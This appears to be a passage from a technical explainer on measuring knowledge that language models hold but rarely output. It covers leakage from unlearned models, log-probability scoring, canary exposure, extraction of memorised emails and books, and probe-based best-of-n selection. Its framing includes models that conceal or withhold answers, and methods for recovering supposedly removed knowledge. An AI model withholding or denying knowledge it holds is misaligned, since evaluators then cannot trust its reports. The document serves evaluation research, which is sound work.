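These curves are nearly identical. Orly and colleagues found this shape for almost every question that greedy decoding gets wrong, on ordinary tasks where the models were not concealing answers. The height and position of the peak help somewhat to distinguish them, but both also depend on the length of the answer and the number of alternatives.

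No curve can be proof, for a more basic reason: for a fixed prompt, the model's next-token probabilities at temperature 1 determine its success rate at every other temperature. Two models with the same probabilities would have the same curve, even if one was withholding the answer and the other was guessing. A temperature sweep can find some answers with fewer samples, but it doesn't add information to those probabilities.

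Comparing how often a model gives the correct answer with how often it gives wrong answers of the same kind is more useful than looking at its success rate alone. Once a model stops refusing to give a ten-digit code, it should produce many different codes if it is guessing and keep producing the same one if it has stored the code. Very high temperatures reduce this difference. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only ten times as likely at temperature 2.

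### Evidence from unlearned models

Unlearned models are good test cases because researchers know which facts the developers tried to remove. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They sampled 1,024 answers per question, counted those that contained a keyword, and calculated a one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of a leak. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but the limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions, which requires about 80 leaking answers out of 1,024.

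Scholten and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, so their limits apply only to the truncated distribution. If a question had produced no leaks, the limit would have been 0.45%. But if the top token had a probability of 91% and a leaking token had the other 9%, the leaking token would never have appeared in their samples. A user who sampled without truncation would see it about once in eleven tries.

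They also found that lowering the temperature reduced leakage but made answers on every subject less varied. Their proposed defence trains the model to be more certain when it answers questions on the forgotten subject, and sets the temperature to zero whenever the model is confident enough. Lowering the temperature only keeps rare answers out of the samples but removes nothing from the model, and anyone who controls the settings can reverse it.

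Reisizadeh and colleagues wanted to know how leakage grows when someone keeps asking. Their measure, leak@k, gives every sampled answer a score from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and takes the expected value of the highest score among k samples. With scores of only 0 and 1 it is the same as pass@k, with a leak counting as a success. To estimate it, they draw n samples, sort the scores from s₁ (the lowest) to sₙ, set s₀ to zero, and compute

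leak@k = Σ (s_j − s_(j−1)) × (1 − C(j−1, k) / C(n, k)), with j running from 1 to n

This equals the highest score in a group of k samples, averaged over every possible group. If four answers score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the highest scores in the six possible pairs are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so leak@2 is 0.67.

The researchers drew 200 samples per question and calculated leak@k for k up to 128, using temperatures and top-p values of 0.2, 0.8 and 1. They also tested greedy decoding. They used three benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model must forget. MUSE-News asks about BBC news stories, and WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, here in biology.

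Top-p mattered more than temperature. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.2, but clearly grew at temperature 0.2 and a top-p of 1. Truncation explains this well, since a top-p of 0.2 removes every competitor whenever the leading token has a probability of at least 20%.

Leakage on TOFU rose steeply when temperature and top-p were both set to 1. The retrained model in this table was trained on data about the other 180 authors but not the 20 in question. GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the researchers' own.

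| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The retrained model "leaked" on 62% of the questions within 128 samples, more than the BLUR-NPO model did, which changes how the other rows should be read. The authors in the questions are fictional, so the retrained model could not have read about them elsewhere. Its correct answers must come from guesses, clues in the questions, patterns it learned from the other authors, or grading errors.

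Finding at least one correct answer in 128 samples is weak evidence that a model is the original rather than the retrained one. Suppose an evaluator considers the two equally likely and picks a TOFU question at random. Finding a correct answer raises the probability that the model is the original only from 50% to 59%, because 88.6% is not much more than 62.2%. Finding none would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 23%.

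The news questions show the same problem. The retrained model produced "669" for the Polish bus route among 64 samples at a temperature of only 0.2. At that temperature the exponent is 5, so a token half as likely as the leader becomes 32 times less likely. The number was therefore probably not a remote possibility for the retrained model, although many different wordings could have led to it. Within 128 samples on other questions, the same model correctly said that hackers had stolen more than "100 gigabytes" of data and that a company wanted to cut "11,000 jobs". Like 669, these answers could have come from other texts or a natural guess, especially as they are round numbers.

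A better test of whether an unlearned model remembers the bus story would be to sample it and a retrained model with the same prompt and settings, and count how many samples from each contain 669. If the unlearned model gave the number in 40 of 200 samples and the retrained model gave it in 2, that would be good evidence of residual knowledge.

Sampling alone can raise the success rate of a model that doesn't know the answers. On TOFU, the retrained model was right 8.3% of the time with greedy decoding and about 17% with sampling at temperature 1, while the original model fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Averages can also hide large changes on individual questions. The NPO model's average rose only from 19.0% to 20.5%, but the questions that leaked under greedy decoding leaked in only 62% of samples, and the rest leaked in 11%.

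A model's confidence in completing an answer is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked an unlearned model for the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of 18%, but after "£45.5" it gave the final zero 86%. The model might have been recalling the price, or it might have been using its knowledge of how people write prices.

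RULE's very low score raises the opposite doubt. In each round, RULE samples answers from the model and trains against those that leak. The resulting model gives correct answers far less often than one never trained on the authors. It may have learned which answers to avoid, which would itself be a trace of the knowledge, or its answers may have become less varied. A leak@128 of 4.1% shows that the facts seldom come out under these settings, but the model may still contain them.

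### Changing the prompt or the weights instead

Temperature cannot change the order of the candidate tokens, so evaluators may want to try methods that can. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed words from a question one at a time to see which ones the original model relied on. Their recovery method, FocusOnKey, then told the unlearned model to focus on those words. On questions the unlearned models had got wrong, FocusOnKey with greedy decoding recovered more correct answers on average than sampling: 51% against 34% for news, 31% against 15% for the Harry Potter books, and 54% against 31% for hazardous biology.

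If the correct answer becomes the model's top choice after a reminder of words already in the question, the model may have switched to it by chance rather than known it all along. Zhang and colleagues tried several combinations of words for each question, so FocusOnKey made more than one attempt at the correct answer. The biology questions were also multiple choice, and after a wrong answer to a question with four options, a random switch to another option is right a third of the time. The results do not include a retrained model that would show how much of the recovery was chance.

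A later comparison does not confirm FocusOnKey's advantage. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with six unlearning methods each. They gave FocusOnKey one attempt and sampling five, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. On direct questions, sampling recovered more than FocusOnKey in 13 of the 18 cases. The change in the number of attempts may explain much of the reversal.

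Qian and colleagues also tried quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Rounding the weights can erase the small changes made during unlearning, and quantization had the highest recovery rate in eight of the 18 cases. For Qwen3-14B after one unlearning method, it recovered 80% of the answers, compared with 18% for sampling. Five samples are a weak test, however, because an answer needs a 45% chance of appearing in each sample to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

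Indirect questions often had higher recovery rates than direct ones. For example, the researchers might ask which continent a person's country of citizenship is in instead of asking for the country itself. They suggest that unlearning suppresses direct recall but leaves related knowledge intact. That may be true, but they report no retrained model here either, and five random guesses among seven continents would include the right one 54% of the time.

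## Reading log-probabilities instead of waiting for a sample

An evaluator who already knows the correct answer and has access to the model's token probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give that answer, without waiting for it to appear in a sample. This works even if the probability is one in a billion. Interpreting the result is harder, because a model gives some probability to nearly every answer, including arbitrary ones.

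### One pass through the answer

To score an answer, the evaluator feeds the model the prompt followed by the answer, a technique known as teacher forcing. The evaluator then adds up the log-probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens.

Suppose a code consists of three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.002, 0.9 and 0.8:

ln 0.002 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 ≈ −6.21 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −6.54

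The probability of the whole code is e^−6.54, or about 0.14%. An evaluator would need about 2,080 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The single pass also shows that the code is rare because the model hardly ever starts it, although the model usually finishes the code once it has started.

Splitting an answer into parts is especially useful when a model tends to refuse. If it opens with "The code is" in 0.2% of samples, and the right code follows in half of those, the success rate is 0.1%. An evaluator who adds those three words to the prompt and scores only the code gets 50%. The 50% figure is a better guide to what the model has stored, though it greatly overstates how often ordinary users will see the right code.

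Direct scoring works best for a known, short answer with few possible wordings. An evaluator who does not know the answer, or who wants to see what kinds of wrong answers the model gives, still has to sample.

### Emails from the training data

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to test whether models could reproduce text from their training data. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

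In one case, the openly available model Pythia 12B gave the correct ending a probability of 16.2%, but greedy decoding could not produce it. The first 36 tokens of the ending were each the model's top choice, but the 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding went wrong there. Given the correct 37th token, all the remaining tokens would have been top choices.

Hayes and colleagues call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n samples have a probability of at least p of reproducing it at least once. In their notation, p is the chance of success the tester wants, and p_z is the probability of the target in one sample. Solving the pass@k condition 1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p for n gives the required number of samples:

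n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

If each query succeeds with probability p_z = 16.2%, the first success takes an average of 1/0.162, or about 6 queries. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 17 queries, since log(0.05)/log(0.838) ≈ 16.95. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the calculated probabilities.

The main experiment used 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in the training data of the Pythia models. Sampling was at temperature 1 from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. With greedy decoding, the 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.3% of the endings. With unlimited sampling, the rate rose to a maximum of 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%.

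These maximums depend on truncation. For the smaller model, about 9,000 of the 10,000 endings had zero probability because they contained a token outside the top 40. Without truncation, every ending would eventually appear, and the maximum would be 100% even for a model that had never seen the emails. The 9.04% is therefore the share of endings that unlimited sampling could extract under these settings, not a direct measure of how much the model memorised.

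Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk when someone samples only a few times. If the tester wants to be 99.9% sure of seeing an ending, sampling from the smaller model takes more than 169 queries to match the greedy rate. Greedy decoding can even rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo had the higher sampling rate at every number of queries.

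With enough queries, a model might reproduce an email it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a 2007 collection used to test spam filters. With 500,000 queries and p = 0.9, the extraction rate was 4.4% for the Enron training emails and 0.3% for the unseen ones. By the formula above, an ending counts as extracted at this setting if its probability is at least 4.6 in a million. The rate was about 15 times as high for the training emails, so most of the Enron extractions probably reflect memorisation. The comparison would be stronger if the unseen emails had also been office correspondence, since spam may be easier or harder to predict.

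### Whole books and near matches

An average over thousands of passages can hide a single work that a model has memorised almost completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the second 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted the second 50 as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, because the tokens must have a geometric mean probability of at least about 87% to meet it.

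The table shows how much of a book lay within endings that reached three higher thresholds. All three models had trained on both books.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
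| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

For random passages from the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%.

Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low probability after one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has not stored a passage.

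A control experiment tested Llama models on books published after their training ended. In one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage's ending had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. The 0.1% threshold for counting a passage is a trillion times higher, so chance is a very poor explanation for the passages that met it.

They also generated a nearly exact copy of the *Harry Potter* book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of only one. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

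Exact matching misses passages that differ only in a comma or a space. Counting these near matches is difficult because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing at most two tokens of a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion versions. Sampling avoids listing them, but reliably measuring a total probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

Several of the same researchers found a method that needs less computation, about as much as generating 20 samples. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) extend each of 20 partial texts with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keep the 20 most probable of the 800 candidates and repeat. After the last step, they add up the probabilities of all the candidates within five token edits of the original. The sum is a lower bound on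 the probability of generating a close version, since the search may have dropped some.

For OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, counting near matches raised the share of extracted Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, it added 1,606 passages, of which 1,289 had a probability of exactly zero in their original wording. In one passage, the main obstacle to an exact match was a space after a dash, and the near matches had a combined probability of at least 77.7%.

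This tolerance is risky when the aim is to test a fact. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B's greedy continuation placed a Japanese handball player at the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Games. The false version differed from the original in only five of 50 tokens, so a five-edit limit would accept it. An evaluator testing for a fact should allow changes in the surrounding words but not in the year, name or code that matters.

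### Ranking a secret among its alternatives

A probability means little without something to compare it with. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, point out that any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data, because the first is more natural English. A fair test of whether a model has memorized a phrase compares that phrase's probability with those of equally natural alternatives.

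Carlini and colleagues planted secrets, which they call canaries, in training data. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. Then they calculated the probabilities of all one billion nine-digit numbers. The planted number was the most probable, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Greedy decoding would have missed it, because the most probable first digit was 0.

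They measure the strength of such a result by its exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real secret)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible codes and the real one ranks fourth. Its exposure is 10 − 2 = 8 bits. If the model had learned nothing about a randomly chosen code, the probability of that code ranking fourth or better would be 4/1,024, or 2^−8. Each extra bit of exposure halves the probability of ranking that high by luck. The nine-digit number had the highest possible exposure for its format, about 30 bits.

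The maximum exposure depends on the number of alternatives, so ranking first among four options gives only two bits. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies exposure to codes planted during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), also makes this point. It adds that comparing likelihoods can detect slight memorisation even when the generated answers show no sign of it.

A secret can have high exposure and still be an unlikely output. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by planting random phrases in its training data. A phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10, roughly the top thousandth of the alternatives. It was still unlikely to appear in a user's email.

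An evaluator can use the same idea on a secret that nobody planted, provided that someone originally chose it at random. For the ten-digit code, the evaluator could score the real code and 9,999 random ones. The probability that the real code would score highest by luck is one in 10,000, or about 13 bits. This could work even if the model gave the code a probability of one in 100 million, which is far too low for practical sampling but 100 times the probability of a blind guess.

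Carlini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the log-probabilities of randomly chosen alternatives so they could measure higher exposures without scoring every alternative. Hayes and colleagues found that such curves fit ordinary text poorly, so this method is better suited to codes with a fixed format.

The real code is as unlikely to come last out of 10,000 by luck as it is to come first. Training the model to avoid the code could put it last, so an evaluator who suspects concealment should plan from the start to check both ends of the ranking.

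Nationalities need a different comparison, because a model that knows nothing about a person may still favour some countries over others. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) correct for this by comparing an answer's probability after the question with its general probability in that kind of context. Suppose a model gives France a probability of 4% for a particular person and 8% for people in general, and gives Bhutan 0.3% and 0.01%. France ranks higher, but naming the person halves its probability and multiplies Bhutan's by 30. The model evidently connects this person with Bhutan, though perhaps only because of the person's name.

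### How high is high enough

For ordinary prose there is no list of equally natural alternatives, so the comparison has to come from similar texts that the model never saw. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this comparison into a formal test. They collect control texts that resemble the ones under suspicion but date from after the model's training, and score everything in the same way. The p-value, meaning the probability of such a high score if the suspected text were just another unseen one, is

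(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

With 999 controls, a text that ranks above all of them gets a p-value of 0.1%. The guarantee holds only if the controls are comparable, and it covers one text at a time. Anyone who tests thousands of texts should expect some false positives.

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Under greedy decoding, the model correctly completed ten tokens for 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

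The probability needed to show memorisation also fell sharply as the ending got longer. To keep false positives rare, a ten-token ending needed a probability above 95%, while a 50-token ending needed one above only about nine in a million. A single threshold for all lengths would either miss long memorised texts or wrongly count short, predictable ones as memorised.

They also compared four books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors. They counted a passage in the older book as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the newer one, excluding quotations from older sources. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds lay between 10^−27 and 10^−21. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages with at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 queries. For a passage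 with a probability of 10^−21, a 95% chance would take about 3 × 10^21 queries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second.

Most of the memorised text would therefore not appear in any realistic number of samples. The 68.5% figure is less reliable than the Wikipedia results because each threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in one control book, and the figure has no accompanying false-positive rate. Cooper and colleagues also stress that falling below the threshold is not evidence against memorisation, because a different prompt might raise the probability.

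These tests detect stored wording, which is only one form of knowledge. A model could know the plot of a novel without having memorised any of its sentences.

### Many wordings, long answers and reasoning

If an answer has several correct wordings, the success rate is the sum of their probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of "computer" and "PC", which may mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so the score of either one understates the probability the model gives to the idea. An evaluator can add up the probabilities of as many correct wordings as possible and treat the total as a lower bound on the success rate. An evaluator can also show the model a proposed answer and read the probability that it replies "True", known as P(True).

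In multiple-choice tests, researchers can check whether this competition could have changed the result. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), it could not have if the total probability of all strings outside the answer list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 50% and 30% and all strings outside the list total 10%, the leader stays ahead even if the whole 10% belongs to synonyms of the runner-up.

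A short wrong answer can score higher than a long correct one, because the probabilities of the tokens are multiplied together. Cooper and colleagues calculate in their study of books that 50 tokens with a probability of 90% each have a combined probability of about 0.5%, and 100 such tokens have only about 0.0027%. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but it can favour long answers full of predictable words, and the result no longer shows how many samples it would take to get the answer. Comparing answers of the same length and format avoids these problems.

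Models that reason before answering are harder to score, because the final answer depends on the reasoning text, or trace. Its probability is a sum over every trace the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

An evaluator can't list every trace but can sample some, calculate the answer's probability after each one and average the results. Suppose the success rate is 0.1% and the evaluator samples 100 traces. If the answer has a probability of 0.1% after every trace, the average is exactly right, whereas counting correct answers would give zero about 90% of the time. But if only one trace in 1,000 contains the fact and makes the answer certain, the evaluator has about a 90% chance of missing every such trace, and averaging is no better than counting.

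### When providers hide the probabilities

All these methods are easy to use with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that offer their models only online often restrict access to the probabilities. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that these models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list when asked for answers in a fixed data format.

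An Anthropic interface lets software written for OpenAI's service use Claude models. The Chinese edition of the interface's guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty. Anthropic warns in the English edition that the interface ignores most unsupported fields without returning an error. An evaluator's program must therefore treat an empty field as missing data, not as a probability of zero.

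Even a service that returns probabilities may return them only for the tokens the model generated and a short list of alternatives at each step. If the list covers the top 20 tokens and the next token of the correct answer is not among them, that token's exact probability is unknown, but it can be no higher than the twentieth token's, which is at most 5%.

The log-probabilities a service returns may also differ from the ones it uses to pick tokens. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a forum user alleges that OpenAI calculated separate values to hide information about special tokens and about sampled tokens outside the top 20. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread. An evaluator can test any service for such discrepancies by sampling repeatedly. An answer with a reported probability of 10% should appear about 100 times in 1,000 samples, and a count of 50 or 150 would be very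 unlikely by chance.

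## Best-of-n: who recognises the right answer?

Producing an answer and recognising it are different skills. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may be able to pick it out of a list, and a model that names the right country only three times in 1,000 may still rate it above its other answers. An evaluator can test for this with best-of-n, which means drawing n samples, scoring each one and keeping the highest-scoring one. How much the result reveals about the model depends on who or what scores the samples.

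### What the selector contributes

Suppose a program prints random three-digit numbers, and a person who knows the code to a door keeps the right one if it appears. After 1,000 numbers, there is a 63% chance that the person has kept the right one, although the program has no information about the code.

The number of samples limits how much a selector can contribute. Picking one sample out of n conveys at most log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 samples. Put another way, selection can make any one answer at most 1,000 times as likely, because 1 − (1 − p)^n is never more than np. The average effect is smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-n shifts the output distribution by at most

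log n − (n − 1)/n

This shift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of each answer it picks. For 1,000 samples, it is at most 5.9 using natural logarithms, or 8.5 bits.

A selector who knows the answer can supply at most about 10 bits by choosing from 1,000 samples. That is enough to identify a nationality, which takes about 7.6 bits if all 200 countries are equally likely. A ten-digit code takes 33 bits, so the other 23 must come from the model, a hint, a grading mistake, or luck at odds of one in ten million.

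Of the possible scorers, an answer key adds the most outside knowledge. With a key, best-of-n succeeds whenever any sample is right, so its success rate is pass@k with k equal to n. An outside verifier, such as a set of software tests or a larger model, also adds knowledge, and a larger model may already know the fact in question. A majority vote adds none, since it only counts the model's own answers, but it doesn't help with rare answers because a country named three times loses to any country named four times. To learn whether the model can tell its rare right answer from its common wrong ones, the evaluator has to use the model itself as the scorer.

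### Letting the model choose

The evaluator removes duplicates from the samples, then shows the model each distinct answer in a new conversation, along with the question but without indicating how often the answer came up. The usual score is P(True), the probability that the model judges the proposed answer correct.

If these scores were unrelated to the truth, the right answer would rank first among 40 distinct answers one time in 40. It would then take luck both to produce the right answer and to rank it first. A single first place is only modest evidence, but the evidence builds up over several questions. With 40 candidates for each of 20 questions, the chance of five or more first places by luck is about 0.01%.

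This test adds the most evidence when the answer is easy to guess, as with the nationality. A model that consistently ranks the right country first is probably not guessing blindly.

A model that recognises the right answer may still be relying on a clue, such as a Swedish-sounding name, since a clue can help it recognise an answer as well as produce one. Testing the model on invented people with similar names can expose this. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model trained to withhold a fact may deny it when someone else proposes it.

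Unlike P(True), which uses only the model's outputs, a probe uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a question and a proposed answer. The probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on these activations to estimate whether the answer is correct.

### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues used both kinds of score to ask whether models hold more knowledge than their outputs reveal. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one, and define knowledge as the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

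K = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

Here Ω is the set of pairs, a is a correct answer, ã is an incorrect one, S is the scoring method, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over paraphrases of the question gives K for the fact. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if not.

K therefore depends on the scoring method. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score that uses its internal computations gives a clearly higher average K than every score that uses only its output probabilities. This is narrower than the everyday sense of knowing something without saying it.

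The test set had about 1,700 questions about who someone married, who made a product, which label released a musician's records and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. For each question, they took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. If these did not include the database's answer (the "gold" answer), they added it by hand, as they did for 64% of questions. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded each answer against the gold one. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the relation.

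They compared the probe with three output-based scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, which was always P(True). This is a relative difference, so a K of 0.70 would be 40% higher than a K of 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B it was 12.5%.

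One of the questions Gemma was asked was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
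| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma usually answered "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. P(True) rated "Volvo Buses" highly but gave "BMW Group" the same score, so that pair did not count as correctly ranked. Only the probe ranked the correct candidate higher in all eight pairs.

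A perfect K is less impressive than it sounds. The probe gave every candidate a score below one half, so as a true-or-false classifier it would have labelled all six false. "Volvo" scored only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". And since the question contains the word "Volvo", a rule that favoured answers repeating a word from the question would have ordered all eight pairs correctly without any knowledge of buses.

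### From ranking to picking

Best-of-n is harder than ranking pairs, because the right answer has to beat every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues connect the two with a formula for the probability that the top-ranked sample is correct:

P(success) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) × [1 − (1 − K^(n−i))^i], with i running from 0 to n

The first part is the probability of drawing i correct samples, and the bracket is the probability that at least one of them outranks all the wrong ones. With one correct sample among 1,000, the bracket reduces to K^999, which is 0.004% when K is 0.99 and 37% when K is 0.999.

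The formula treats every comparison as independent, which makes the task look harder than it is. Many wrong samples are copies of each other, and a right answer that outscores one copy outscores them all. With 50 distinct wrong answers, a K of 0.99 gives the right answer a 61% chance of scoring highest, so a scorer that gets nearly every pair right can still often miss a rare answer.

In practice, the probe was only slightly better than simpler selectors. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

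| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Answer key | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Probe, with the gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

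The answer key's 44.3% is the share of questions with at least one correct sample. The probe selected a correct sample for 23.7% of questions, just over half that share. For the other 20.6%, the samples included a correct answer but the probe selected a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have guessed these correct answers rather than known them. A better probe might recognise more of them, but on this evidence, crediting the models with every correct answer in their 1,000 samples would overstate what they could recognise by a factor of nearly two.

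The probe's lead over a majority vote is only 1.7 points. The selectors did not include P(True), the strongest output-based score, so the probe's lead over the best method without internal access may be even smaller. Gemma had the widest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, one point over greedy decoding. This can happen because K depends on how a scorer ranks every correct wording against the wrong answers, while best-of-n needs only one correct answer at the top.

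Output probabilities also contain some of this unused knowledge. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that correct answers often appear among a model's high-probability candidates even when the model gives a wrong or unsure answer.

### Right answers that never appeared

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the gold answer to the candidates for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer about one time in six, or for 9% of all questions. They also give a figure of 7.2%, which counts only the cases where the model assigns the gold answer a probability below 1%.

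That condition should exclude almost nothing, because an answer with a probability of 1% has only a 0.004% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. Most of the difference between the two figures is therefore probably due to something else, such as the averaging method. The lower figure is safer to cite because it comes with direct confirmation that the model was unlikely to produce the answer.

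Chance can't explain either figure. The models gave more than 200 distinct answers per question about spouses, so a random ranking would put the gold answer first less than 0.5% of the time. The probe may have scored the gold answer highly because the model knew the fact or because of the answer's form.

### What the probe may have learned

Researchers train a probe on labelled answers, so its judgements are not quite the model's own. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 questions per model. The correct examples were greedy answers that matched the database's wording exactly, and the incorrect ones were answers to the same questions sampled at temperature 2. They preferred questions the model could already answer, so that the probe would learn how the model represents a fact it knows.

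The probe could learn facts from its training questions and apply them to the test questions, so the researchers kept overlapping facts out of the two sets. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, using either word frequencies or averages of the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens before the model processes them. On one correct and one incorrect answer per question, these classifiers scored between 49% and 51%, while the probe scored 64%. This is good evidence that the probe did not succeed by memorising its training facts.

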